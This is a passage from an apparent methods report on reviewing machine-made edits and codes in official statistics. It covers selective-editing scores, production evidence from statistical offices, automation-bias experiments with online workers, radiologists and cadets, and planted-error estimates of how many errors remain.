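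Coders can make the same mistake because they overlooked the same instruction. In an example from medical coding that Lyberg repeats, one rule gives diagnosis X the code 111, and a later rule changes it to 123 if the certificate also lists diagnosis Y. If two coders stop reading after the first rule, they will outvote a third who reads both, and the system will record an error for the third coder.

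Staff at the center suspected that this was happening to their best people. Harris and French found some support for this suspicion, though the effect was smaller than one might expect. When two good coders outvoted another good coder, the expert sided with the outvoted coder alone in 15.7% of cases. When a good coder and a poor coder outvoted a good one, the expert did so in 22.1% of cases.

The Census Bureau's method counted a clerk's code as wrong only if two other clerks agreed on a different one, so the measured error rate could never exceed one third, however badly the clerks coded. Supervisors also found cases in which the outvoted code was right.

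Agreement among people is therefore a convenient substitute for the truth, but judging a model by it can be unfair. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an expert judged codes without knowing whether people or language models had assigned them. Overall, the expert preferred neither, and sometimes rejected interpretations that the human coders had agreed on. The study used only one expert and one dataset, so it shows that human consensus can be disputed, but not that it is usually wrong.

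Running a language model twice is a poor substitute for two independent coders, because the second run will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. Using two different models may work better. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by different models found 56.7% of planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two by the same model, but the 56.7% came from one of the more favourable pairings.

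For descriptive text, an office can ask a person to supply a fact instead of a wording. Before seeing the model's note on household credit, a statistician could open the central bank's description and write down the year the series began to include credit unions. A program could then compare that year with the one in the note. This takes longer than reading a diff, but the model's wording can't influence the statistician's answer. The check still fails if the central bank's description is out of date, because the model and the statistician will then copy the same wrong year.

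## Production evidence on which edits people should review

An office that can't have people check every machine edit has to choose which ones to send to review. Its production records can help, because they show what reviewers changed and how much those changes affected the totals.

### How little most corrections matter

Granquist (1997), in *The New View on Editing*, concluded from numerous evaluations that improvements in quality did not justify the cost of editing, which then took 20–40% of survey budgets. In economic surveys, the largest 10–15% of changes made up about 90% of the total change, and the largest 5–10% were enough to bring an estimate within 1% of its final value. Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning*, reported that editing still takes up to 20% of production resources.

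Much of this work ends without a change. In its 2009 quality guidelines, Statistics Canada says that the share of warnings that point to real errors is often as low as 20–30%. The other warnings lead editors to check figures that are already correct.

The guidelines call further editing "over-editing" when it has a negligible effect on the final estimates. It delays publication and can lead to the "creative editing" described earlier. The guidelines suggest editors eventually introduce as many errors as they correct.

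Offices can often greatly reduce manual review. In an experiment on a Swedish survey of wages and employment, a researcher removed unnecessary rules, loosened others and ranked the remaining cases by their likely effect. This cut manual review by about 85% without significantly affecting quality.

An office has to compare reported values with final ones to find out whether it over-edits. Oliver and Thompson (2007), in *Measuring Edit Efficiency in the Economic Directorate of the U.S. Census Bureau*, set out measures for this and applied them to a survey of about 8,000 wholesalers. They checked what share of reported values changed and whether an analyst or a program changed them. They sorted the changes by size, from less than 10% up to a factor of 900 or more, which suggests that a firm reported in dollars instead of thousands. For each size group, they compared the weighted totals before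 and after editing. The weights matter because a sampled firm with a weight of 50 stands for 50 firms, so a $1,000 change in its sales moves the estimated total by $50,000.

Studies of this kind usually take the fully edited total as the benchmark. Barragán and colleagues do so in a pilot on Spanish service firms, and call a partly edited total's distance from it "pseudo-bias". If the total stops changing after editors have dealt with the biggest changes, more review of the same kind is probably a waste of time, but the total can still be wrong. If every wholesaler leaves online sales out of its report, no single figure looks odd, and the total is too low both before and after editing.

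### A score for each edit

Selective editing ranks records by their possible effect on a published figure. A common form of the score is

score = survey weight × |reported value − expected value| ÷ estimated total.

The expected value might be the firm's figure from last year or the median for similar firms. The score is the share of the total that would be in error if the expected value were right and the reported one wrong. *Selective Editing in Python*, a guide to a tool from Britain's Office for National Statistics, lists much the same inputs: the firm's return, a predicted value, a weight, a standardising factor and a threshold.

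With machine edits, an office already has two versions of each value and can compare them directly:

score = survey weight × |edited value − original value| ÷ estimated total.

This is how far the total moves if a reviewer accepts the edit. Here are three invented edits, with an estimated total of 10,000.

| Edit | Weight | Original | Edited | Weighted change | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
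| A | 1 | 5,000 | 5 | 4,995 | 49.95% | 1 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 12 | 40 | 0.40% | 3 |
| C | 50 | 3 | 4 | 50 | 0.50% | 2 |

Without the weights, edit C would come last, because it changes the value by only 1. If the office sets the threshold at 1%, a person reviews only edit A. If B and C are both wrong, the total is then too high by 90, or 0.9% of 10,000. An office that can't accept an error that large could lower the threshold to 0.45%, so that a person also reviews edit C. To choose a threshold for real data, the office can take a past file that people reviewed in full and calculate how wrong the total would have been at each threshold.

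Edit A has by far the highest score, but it is probably right, since the firm seems to have reported in euros instead of thousands of euros. The score measures how much an edit matters but not how likely it is to be wrong. Barragán and colleagues include both by multiplying the weight by the probability that the value is wrong and by the expected size of the error. They estimate the last two from past surveys for which the office kept both the raw and the corrected values. *Selective Editing Using Contamination Model* (2022) also multiplies by a measure of suspicion, and reports that a sliding scale worked better than a yes or no.

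Suppose past reviews show edits like A to be wrong 1% of the time, edits like B 50% and edits like C 10%. Multiplying the scores by these rates gives 0.50% for A, 0.20% for B and 0.05% for C. Edit A still comes first, but B now ranks above C. The rates should come from the same model version that made the edits under review, because a new version may make different mistakes.

The adapted score also cannot detect errors that a model fails to correct, because the edited and original values are identical and the score is zero. An office therefore needs to run the ordinary score on the edited file as well, comparing every value with the expected one.

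### Small edits that add up

In an employment survey, a model might wrongly count the owner as an employee and add 1 to each of 400 records, each with a weight of 5. If the estimated total is 10,000, each edit scores 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.05%, so none reaches a reviewer. Together, the edits raise the total by 400 × 5 = 2,000, or 20%.

Random errors of the same size would distort the total much less. If each of the 400 edits were equally likely to add or subtract 1, most would cancel out, and the total would typically be off by about 5 × √400 = 100, or 1%. Selective editing depends on this cancelling, which doesn't happen when a single model repeats the same mistake.

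Comparing the total before and after editing, one of the automatic checks described earlier, would reveal the jump but not its cause. To find the cause, an office can group edits by pattern and score each group:

group score = |sum of weight × (edited value − original value)| ÷ estimated total.

The 400 edits form an obvious group because they all add exactly 1. Their group score is 20%. A reviewer who reads a handful of them can probably spot the misunderstanding and reject the whole group. It is also useful to group edits by industry, model version or the instruction the model was following. Oliver and Thompson's size groups work similarly, since they can show that many trivial-looking changes add up to a large one.

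Grouping fails if nobody thinks of the right pattern, but a random sample of low-scoring edits doesn't depend on finding one. Suppose the model made 1,000 edits below the threshold, the 400 wrong ones and 600 correct ones. A reviewer checks 50 at random and finds that 20 are too high by 1. Each has a weight of 5, so together they add 20 × 5 = 100 to the total. The sample covers one edit in 20, so the office multiplies by 20 and estimates that the low-scoring edits have raised the total by 2,000. It can subtract this amount straight away and then look for the fault in the model.

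With selective editing alone, an office generally doesn't know how biased its estimate is. *Probability-Sampling Approach to Editing* therefore recommends combining selective editing with a random sample. The combined method did well in a simulation.

The correction is rough with a sample this small. Another sample of 50 edits would usually include between 13 and 27 wrong ones, which would put the estimate between 1,300 and 2,700. The sample may also contain no examples of rare errors. A reviewer who notices only half of the errors, as the Swedish rule of thumb suggests, would lead the office to subtract 1,000 instead of 2,000. The sampled edits are therefore worth checking much more carefully than the rest, preferably by independent verification.

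### Scores for codes and text

A code is either right or wrong, so its error can't be measured by size. Barragán and colleagues score each code by multiplying the person's survey weight by the probability that the code is wrong. A person with a weight of 300 and a 10% chance of a wrong code scores 30, while a person with a weight of 50 and a 40% chance scores 20. The first person's code goes to review first, even though it is less likely to be wrong, because that person represents more people.

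Descriptive text has no survey weight and no total that an edit could change. Counting the changed words is a poor substitute for these measures, because one word reversed the meaning of the credit-union note. Errors in text also don't cancel out. If one note gives a date that is too early and another gives one that is too late, both notes are wrong.

An office can instead rank text edits by what they change and how many series they affect. For example, it could give 1 point for punctuation, 10 for other wording and 100 for dates, units or coverage, then multiply by the number of series that share the note. A new comma in a note shared by 40 series would score 40, and the credit-union edit would score 100 even if its note belonged to a single series. A program that compares protected items can assign many of these points automatically. The point values are a matter of judgement, so someone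 should regularly read a random sample of the low-scoring edits to check whether they are harmless.

### How offices divide the work

Statistical offices have been trying machine learning in data editing for several years. UNECE's *Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2021) draws on 21 pilot studies from a project that ended in 2020. Choi's *AI for Official Statistics* (2024) lists a 2023 paper on the organisational side of editing with machine learning.

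In many of these projects, the model only selects records for a person to review. Barragán and colleagues used such a model in Spain's part of the European Health Interview Survey to find people whose recorded social class was probably wrong. Staff first reviewed 5,000 records in full, and experts used the results to set a threshold. The half of the records that the model ranked highest contained about 75% of those with errors, compared with the 50% expected in a random half. Staff completed the editing later, when they examined the aggregated results.

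*A Score Function to Prioritize Editing in Household Survey Data* (Forteza and García-Uribe, 2025) reports more detailed results from Spain's central bank. The bank surveys about 6,300 households on their wealth and debts, and editors read every interview. If an answer seems seriously wrong or incomplete and editors can't resolve it from the file, the survey company calls the household again. The researchers trained a model on the 2017 and 2020 surveys to predict which interviews would need such a call. The model used about 275 variables, including words from the interviewers' comments.

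| Threshold | Interviews sent to review | Serious cases found | Reviewed interviews that were serious cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 10% | 31% | 52% |
| 0.20 | 25% | 56% | 37% |
| 0.14 | 40% | 71% | 30% |
| 0.10 | 57% | 84% | 25% |

The choice of threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a serious case than to read a good interview unnecessarily. At the lowest threshold in the table, editors would read more than half of the interviews and still miss 16% of the serious cases. The model remained useful on the 2022 survey, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. Given one household that needed a call and one that didn't, it scored the household that needed the call higher 73% of the time.

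Those models learn from past corrections. For a new dataset, nobody knows yet what an error looks like, so the Australian Bureau of Statistics has been assessing methods that don't need past corrections. *Machine learning for anomaly detection in business administrative data for statistical purposes* (Wuolanne, Pocknee and Leinweber, 2025) describes methods that score how unusual each record is. The bureau can combine that score with a measure of the record's importance to decide what people review, and can turn recurring anomalies into new validation rules. The work also covers predicting the corrected values, according to the programme of the International Statistical Institute's 2025 conference session *Real-World Machine Learning Applications in Official Statistics*. It is hard to measure how well such methods work because there is no list of known errors to compare with. Coding is further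 along, and the bureau's *How we develop, deploy and manage artificial intelligence* lists applying standard classifications among its current uses of machine learning.

*Time series editing using ML* describes another method that considers both suspicion and size. A neural network trained on series that people approved in earlier production rounds tries to reproduce each new one. The system flags a series based on how badly the network reproduces it and on the level of the reported figures. Preliminary results suggest that the network finds unusual patterns that can complement the existing rules.

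Statistics Sweden has built machine learning into its standard production process. Since 2023, it has had a fixed sequence of steps for models used in editing, imputation and coding, according to *The process for machine learning at Statistics Sweden* (2025). The office first considers users' needs and the risks of the task, then develops and validates a model, and puts it into production with a maintenance plan. It says the process has supported several projects, but gives no figures for how much of the work the models do. For the new version of the European industry classification, it has combined model and manual coding.

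### Automatic coding of work injuries

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) does publish such figures. For its Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses (SOII), employers describe each case in a few short sentences. *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* (Measure) gives the example of a sanitation worker who slipped on a wet floor while mopping a gym and fractured an arm. The codes for this case are janitor, fracture, arm, fall and floor.

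Until 2014, people assigned every code. Now a model suggests each code, and BLS uses it if the model's confidence is above a set threshold. Staff assign the rest. The table shows the share of codes the model assigned in selected survey years, according to BLS's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025).

| Code | 2014 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
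| Occupation | 26% | 90% | 65% | 83% | 89% |
| Nature of injury | 0% | 94% | 73% | 95% | 72% |
| Part of body | 0% | 91% | 70% | 95% | 82% |
| Source of injury | 0% | 71% | 50% | 92% | 84% |
| Secondary source | 0% | 91% | 73% | 94% | 79% |
| Event | 0% | 73% | 66% | 93% | 81% |

The drop in 2020 was deliberate. Covid-19 was new and the model had no training examples of it, so BLS had staff code every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", whatever the model's confidence. It then added these cases to the training data, and the shares recovered. Other offices could copy this rule, because a model can give wrong answers with high confidence on topics missing from its training data.

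In 2023 BLS moved to a new version of its injury classification. The shares for all five injury codes fell, while the share for occupation, which uses a different classification, rose, so the new classification is the most likely reason for the fall. An office that plans its staffing around a model should expect to need more people whenever a classification changes.

These shares measure how often the model was confident, not how often it was right. BLS's *Note to Reviewer* cites a 2014 study that found the machine's codes as accurate as those of trained coders, and sometimes more so. BLS has since replaced that kind of model twice, so the study is weak evidence about the current one.

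CodIA, Statistics Spain's tool for coding descriptions of businesses, chooses among 664 categories, often from only a few words. Barragán and colleagues report that the first version chose the right category for 63% of about 1,000 expert-checked descriptions. Accuracy rose to 69% after the team added synthetic examples, many of them written by language models. It was 53% on a harder test that included questions from puzzled users. CodIA can code on its own or suggest several codes to a person. With errors in about three cases out of ten, suggesting codes to a person seems safer, unless the office accepts only the tool's highest-confidence answers.

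Dumpert (2025), in *On the Interplay of Legal Requirements, Quality Aspects and Ethical Risks*, writes that with a model handling the routine cases, staff in German official statistics can now concentrate on important or difficult cases and on checking the model's results. They will probably finish fewer cases an hour and make more mistakes per case than before, because the easy cases are gone. Dumpert considers a wrong code for a single person acceptable as long as the statistics as a whole are accurate. But a model may also ignore occupations that were rare in its training data, and a small group could then almost disappear from the tables while overall accuracy still looked good.

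### Errors that nobody flagged

A production record contains a correction only if a rule, a model or a person flagged the value, so models trained on such records can miss the same errors. In the Spanish wealth survey, the best predictor of a repeat call was how early in the fieldwork the interview took place. Interviewers make more mistakes at the start, but the central bank also examines more of their interviews then, so the model's predictions may reflect where people looked for errors as well as where errors occurred.

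Selective review can make this worse over time. In the Spanish health survey, each record that staff review joins the training data for the model's next version. If staff review only records with high scores, the model gets no new examples of the errors in low-scoring records and will probably keep giving them low scores. The same can happen with automatic coding, because wrong codes assigned with high confidence never reach the staff who might correct them. Adding a random sample of low-scoring or high-confidence cases to the training data reduces the problem, though only for errors that reviewers recognise.

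Edit records can also show corrections to the wrong fields. An older editing program at the US Census Bureau almost always treated a firm's total payroll as correct. It therefore left payroll errors in place and changed other, apparently correct figures to match. Anyone judging the program by its log would have seen many corrections and no sign of trouble with payroll.

An unchanged value is ambiguous too, unless the audit record shows whether anyone checked it. Without that information, a later model may treat unchecked values as examples of correct ones.

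## Controlled experiments with people checking suggested data

Researchers who choose the errors themselves can count exactly how many a reviewer catches and change one feature of the task at a time. But most participants have been online workers or students who know little about the data they are checking.

### Emission figures from company tables

Beck and colleagues, who also defined the four review outcomes described earlier, ran the experiment closest to reviewing machine edits. They showed 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables each from company reports. Above each table was a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the worker had to decide whether the figure was correct. Companies report greenhouse gas emissions in three "scopes", which cover their own operations, the energy they buy, and everything else along their supply chain.

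The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and the suggestions were wrong for four of them and right for three.

| Error in the suggested value | Workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Digits mixed up | 82% |
| Value from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| Value that breaks a definition | 31% |

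Workers could catch the first two kinds of error by comparing the suggestion with the table. To catch the third, they had to apply a rule, such as the requirement that a figure cover the whole company. Most workers missed this third kind of error, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

Workers who didn't understand a definition also rejected correct values. Only 21% accepted the correct suggestion for BlackBerry. To recognize that it was correct, workers had to know that companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways.

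Overall, workers judged about two thirds of the seven suggestions correctly. This is only modestly better than rejecting every suggestion, which would have been correct for four of the seven (57%).

Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how well people would have done without them. The 31% may reflect automation bias, or the definitions may have been hard. Either way, wrong values would enter an office's database. Training people in the definitions would help if the definitions were the problem, but it might do little to reduce automation bias.

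### Effort, money and attitudes

Half of the workers had to type the right value whenever they marked one as wrong. This group accepted more wrong values but rejected fewer right ones, and its accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. In a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the workers, accuracy was the same in both groups.

The paper's abstract states more strongly that requiring corrections reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. It omits the drop in wrongly rejected values. A plausible reason for that drop is that workers who have to find the right value sometimes discover that the suggested one was correct.

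A reviewer who sees that both versions of a note are faulty has to write a third, which gives them a reason to accept the suggested version instead. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones they reject. Rejecting a suggestion would then create no extra work for the first group.

A bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. Half of the workers could earn an extra £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The average worker could expect about 7.5 pence from it, so this was a weak test of incentives. An office also can't learn much from it about rewards for speed, such as the cash awards that American mortality coders used to receive for volume.

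Early mistakes by the supposed AI had no clear effect either. Workers whose first three suggestions were all wrong treated the remaining seven much like workers whose first three were all right. This is mildly reassuring, but a session of ten tables is too short to build the trust that people develop over months of good edits.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct values. Workers who hadn't taken the survey, more than half of the sample, performed much like those who favoured AI.

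Most of the scored suggestions were wrong, which gave sceptical reviewers an advantage because they were quick to reject. The result therefore doesn't show that an office needs sceptics. The example below uses invented reviewers to show how this changes when most edits are right.

| | Sceptical reviewer | Trusting reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values caught | 75% | 65% |
| Right values rejected | 25% | 15% |
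| Accuracy with 4 wrong values out of 7 | 75% | 74% |
| Accuracy with 10 wrong values out of 100 | 75% | 83% |

Over 100 edits, the sceptical reviewer catches one more error than the trusting reviewer but also rejects nine more good edits. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

### Comparing by eye and typing again

Psychologists at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, have run simpler experiments in which students check numbers that someone has typed from paper forms. The experiments involve no AI and the right answer is always on the paper, so they test how well people compare two versions of the same data.

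The largest experiment, *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019), randomly assigned 412 students to one of four methods. Some compared the screen with the paper original by eye, some read the original aloud to themselves as they checked, and some had a partner read it to them. The rest used double entry, in which the student types all the data again and a program lists every cell where the two versions differ. Double entry was substantially more accurate than the other methods. It is close to independent verification, since the student types from the paper original and not from the first version.

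Two conference posters from the same laboratory give more detail. Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues tested 38 students on 680 entries each in 2011 (*Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*). Maxim, Curtis and colleagues tested 101 students on 520 entries each (*Double Entry*, 2015), apparently as an earlier stage of the larger experiment.

| Method | Errors left, compared with double entry (38 students) | Errors left, compared with double entry (101 students) | Extra time that double entry took (101 students) |
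|---|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud alone | not tested | 2 times | 34% |
| Checking by eye | 25 times | 2.4 times | 45% |
| Partner reading aloud | 2.4 times | 4.7 times | 60% |

A small change in the double-entry group's average would change the ratio of 25 a lot, because that group left only about half an error each. The poster's own abstract gives the ratio as 14. Having a partner read aloud did well in the smaller test, where only seven students used it, but did worst of all in the later one. Only the advantage of double entry is consistent. *A comparison of error detection rates* (2003) found the same advantage over reading aloud among paid staff who entered medical data in Japan.

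Double entry didn't remove every error. Barchard and colleagues found that where errors remained, the students had always made the two entries match, sometimes by changing a correct entry and so adding a new error. After the program showed a mismatch, these students apparently either resolved it without checking the paper or misread the paper. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving the mismatches to a new person, much as Beck and colleagues suggest separating judging from correcting.

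Reviewers can easily make the same mistake with a diff. If a program changes a firm's turnover from 340 to 430, the quickest way to finish is to pick whichever figure looks more plausible, without opening the questionnaire.

These experiments are also relevant to how an office measures review quality. Beck and colleagues point out that researchers often judge AI-assisted coding by how well two people agree. If both people saw the same suggestion, they may agree because both accepted the same error.

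### Radiologists and wrong advice

Experiments with professionals come mostly from medicine. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on a standard scale for breast images. As in occupation coding, an expert looks at the evidence and chooses from a fixed list. The radiologists also saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

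*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment, in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. The last two columns of the table give the share of readings in which the reader correctly called a scan unremarkable, for scans on which the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there.

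| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans called unremarkable, without AI | Brain scans called unremarkable, with false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both experiments. On the brain scans, it seems to have completely protected the most experienced readers from wrong suggestions, but each percentage in those columns is based on only 30 readings. On the mammograms, even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

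The drop from 82% to 46% compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of it may reflect how much the right suggestions helped the radiologists, not harm from the wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

A newer experiment did include readings without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on work led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, published in July 2026. Ten readers judged 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The tool missed a cancer in 14 of the mammograms. The typical reader detected 71% of these cancers unaided but only 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these images slightly less closely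 when using the tool.

This may be the most important result in the medical literature for statistical offices, because a missed cancer corresponds to an error that a model leaves in the data. The marks in a diff may lead reviewers to assume that the unmarked text is fine. A reviewer who would have noticed a wrong year in a note without marks could overlook it in a note with four commas marked in green.

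However, on the 14 healthy images that the tool had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and only 21% without it. They therefore reported fewer cancers on both sets of images when they used the tool. Some of the drop from 71% to 39% may come from greater caution about raising an alarm in the second round, rather than from trust in this particular tool. The tool's low scores may also have reassured readers. On one healthy image, six of the ten readers saw something suspicious when they worked unaided, but only two did when the tool marked three areas with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100.

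Computer suggestions may harm the performance of the best reviewers most. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises an older study of computer prompts on mammograms. The prompts raised the share of cancers found by the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six best. An average across all readers would have hidden this difference, so an office that tests a review tool should report results for strong and weak reviewers separately.

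### Military cadets and experts at their own work

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. They gave an answer, usually read a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The recommendation was randomly correct or incorrect.

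In the easier rounds, where all the features were visible, the public switched to the AI's answer in about 18% of the cases where it was wrong, and the cadets did so in about 8%. These figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, knowledge of AI and performance in practice rounds. The paper's headline rates, 9.0% and 3.9%, are lower, apparently because they include cases where the AI's advice was right.

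The researchers suggest that military training may explain the difference, but they didn't test this. In the practice rounds the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, about what guessing would give. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so part of what looks like bias in the public may be sensible behaviour. An office should likewise expect a new employee reviewing an unfamiliar series to tend to agree with the model, because that employee has no better information.

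Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of cases, and conclude that distrust was more common than overreliance. That conclusion looks doubtful. The public made 7,020 decisions, 45% of them with AI advice and half in the easier rounds, which gives about 1,580. The analysis covers 1,592 decisions, so it almost certainly included people whose first answer already agreed with the advice. Anyone who was right from the start and kept their answer would then be counted as rejecting correct advice.

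Whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a person made little difference. The public changed their answers in 12.1% of cases with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice, and the cadets in 6.5% and 6.1%. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment on clinicians in which wrong advice was equally harmful under either label. People seem to react more to the suggestion than to its source, which makes the old tests of verifiers more relevant to AI.

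Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, are more optimistic about experts. They count nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four studies that found no bias had experts do tasks from their own work. Most of the nine that found it used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, or gave experts an unfamiliar task. Three studies of experts doing their own work did find automation bias, but the evidence was much weaker. They conclude that much of the bias in the literature may come from participants who had no reason to care about the answer.

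This explanation is reasonable but weakly supported. The breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, and the survey compares studies that differ in many ways besides who took part. The mammography experiments don't fit the pattern well either, since reading mammograms is part of radiologists' regular work. One could reply that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. A statistician's review has real consequences, but they are usually less visible than a missed cancer, and the person who approved the note may never hear about them.

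### Remedies in the review tool

The simplest change to a tool that might make reviewers more careful is to have them decide before they see the suggestion. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation first, and that forming a view beforehand can lead to more accurate decisions. This agrees with the American death-certificate study, in which experts attributed fewer errors to coders when they could see earlier codes. Deciding first doesn't always prevent errors. Everyone in the aircraft experiment answered before seeing the advice, and some still switched to a wrong answer. That experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it didn't measure how much the order helped.

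If reviewers must choose a code before seeing the model's suggestion, they have to code each case from scratch, which removes most of the time the model saves. Checking numbers this way can take less work. Before revealing that a program has changed Firm B's turnover from 340 to 430, the tool could show the firm's past figures and ask for a plausible range. If the reviewer enters 320 to 370, an edit to 430 will stand out. Doing this for every edit would be tedious, so an office would probably reserve it for edits that greatly affect a published total.

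RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* reports that Dratsch suggested other remedies, including showing the probability of each output and making users feel accountable for their decisions. The mammography experiment tested none of these, but Kahn and colleagues tested something like a confidence display by describing some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases with the first description and 4.6% with the second, while the public's rates were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The paper's summary statistics give overall rates about twice as high, so the ratio between the cadets' two figures is safer to use than the figures themselves.

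In that experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets gained nothing by paying attention to it. A confidence display can only help if the model's confidence is informative. In an invented example, 8 of 100 edits are wrong and a reviewer normally catches 40% of errors. The tool then marks 20 edits as doubtful. The reviewer reads those carefully and catches 70% of the errors among them, but skims the other 80 and catches only 30%.

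| | Errors among the 20 doubtful edits | Errors among the other 80 | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | – | – | 3.2 of 8 |
| Marks that identify most errors | 6 | 2 | 4.8 of 8 |
| Marks placed at random | 1.6 | 6.4 | 3.0 of 8 |

Marking the model's doubtful cases for reviewers raises the detection rate from 40% to 60% when the marks are good, but lowers it slightly when they are useless. An office should therefore use past edits to check whether the doubtful cases are wrong more often than the others before it marks them.

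Experiments on AI explanations have had conflicting results. Ziadeh and Knoche describe some studies in which explanations made people more confident in their conclusions and others in which explanations raised doubts. Showing people evidence against a recommendation made them spend more time on it in some experiments but only added to their workload in others. Beck and colleagues cite work in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the AI's suggestion was correct. According to a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs encourage people to verify the output independently. If so, a link to the source document is more useful than the model's explanation of its edit.

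The case for a forced delay, in which the tool disables the "accept" button for some seconds, is also uncertain. None of these experiments tested one, but Beck and colleagues measured how long people took. Workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, and total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. In the adjusted model, slower workers were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong values, but they also rejected more right ones. People who choose to take their time may differ from people forced to wait, who can spend the wait looking at something else. A ten-second delay on each of 300 edits takes 50 minutes, while a delay on only the 30 that change a date, a unit or a definition takes five.

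### Hundreds of edits, most of them right

A statistician who reviews a real file meets far fewer errors than the participants in these experiments did. The suggestions were wrong in 57% of the scored cases on emissions, about half of those on aircraft and 30% of those in the 2023 mammography experiment, whereas the share in a production file might be 2%. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share of a better model's errors, both because they are less alert and because the remaining errors are mainly subtle.

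The sessions were also short. Beck's workers averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest, which may reflect practice, fading attention or both. At 48 seconds each, 300 edits take four hours. If six of them are wrong, the reviewer would come across one about every 40 minutes. Ziadeh and Knoche write that people who tire of searching through text or images tend to look only at what the AI has highlighted.

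In other respects, a statistician who has worked on household credit for years has an advantage, because they know which institutions the series covers and roughly how large it should be. This should help most with errors that break a definition, where the online workers did worst. But those workers had the company's table on the same screen, while a statistician may have to look for the source in another system.

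Until an office has tested its own reviewers, it can use the emissions experiment for a rough estimate. Suppose two of the six wrong edits contain mixed-up digits, two take a value from the wrong place and two break a definition. At the rates Beck and colleagues measured, a reviewer would catch about 1.6, 1.5 and 0.6 of them, or 3.8 in total (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). More than 60% of the errors left in the file would be definition errors. A statistician who knows the series would probably catch more of those than an online worker, but might also miss more of the simple errors by the fourth hour.

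## Planted errors and tests of AI reviewers

An office can replace such borrowed figures with its own by planting known errors in the files its reviewers check. The same test works for an AI model that checks another model's output, and researchers have published several such tests since 2025.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Suppose an office hides 40 wrong edits in a file and a reviewer catches 28 of them, a detection rate of 70%. With so few planted errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 55% to 82%. Narrowing it to five percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 320 planted errors, which an office could spread over several months.

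If the same reviewer also found 14 real errors, and real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 20 in total (14 / 0.70) and about 6 remain. Using the ends of the interval instead of 70% gives between 3 and 12 remaining errors.

With two reviewers, an office can make a similar estimate without planting anything. Suppose reviewer A finds 12 errors, reviewer B finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. A found 8 of B's 10 errors, which suggests that A catches 80% of all errors. If A's 12 errors are 80% of the total, the total is 15. In general,

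total ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (12 × 10) / 8 = 15.

Together they found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 errors, so about one remains.

The formula only works if an error that A misses is no harder for B to find than any other. That is unlikely when both saw the same machine suggestion. Suppose the file also contains 10 wrong edits that look so plausible that both reviewers accept them. Their lists don't change, so the formula still gives 15, but the file had 25 errors and 11 remain. The office can reduce this problem by having B work from the source without seeing the machine's edit, although independent coders sometimes make the same mistake.

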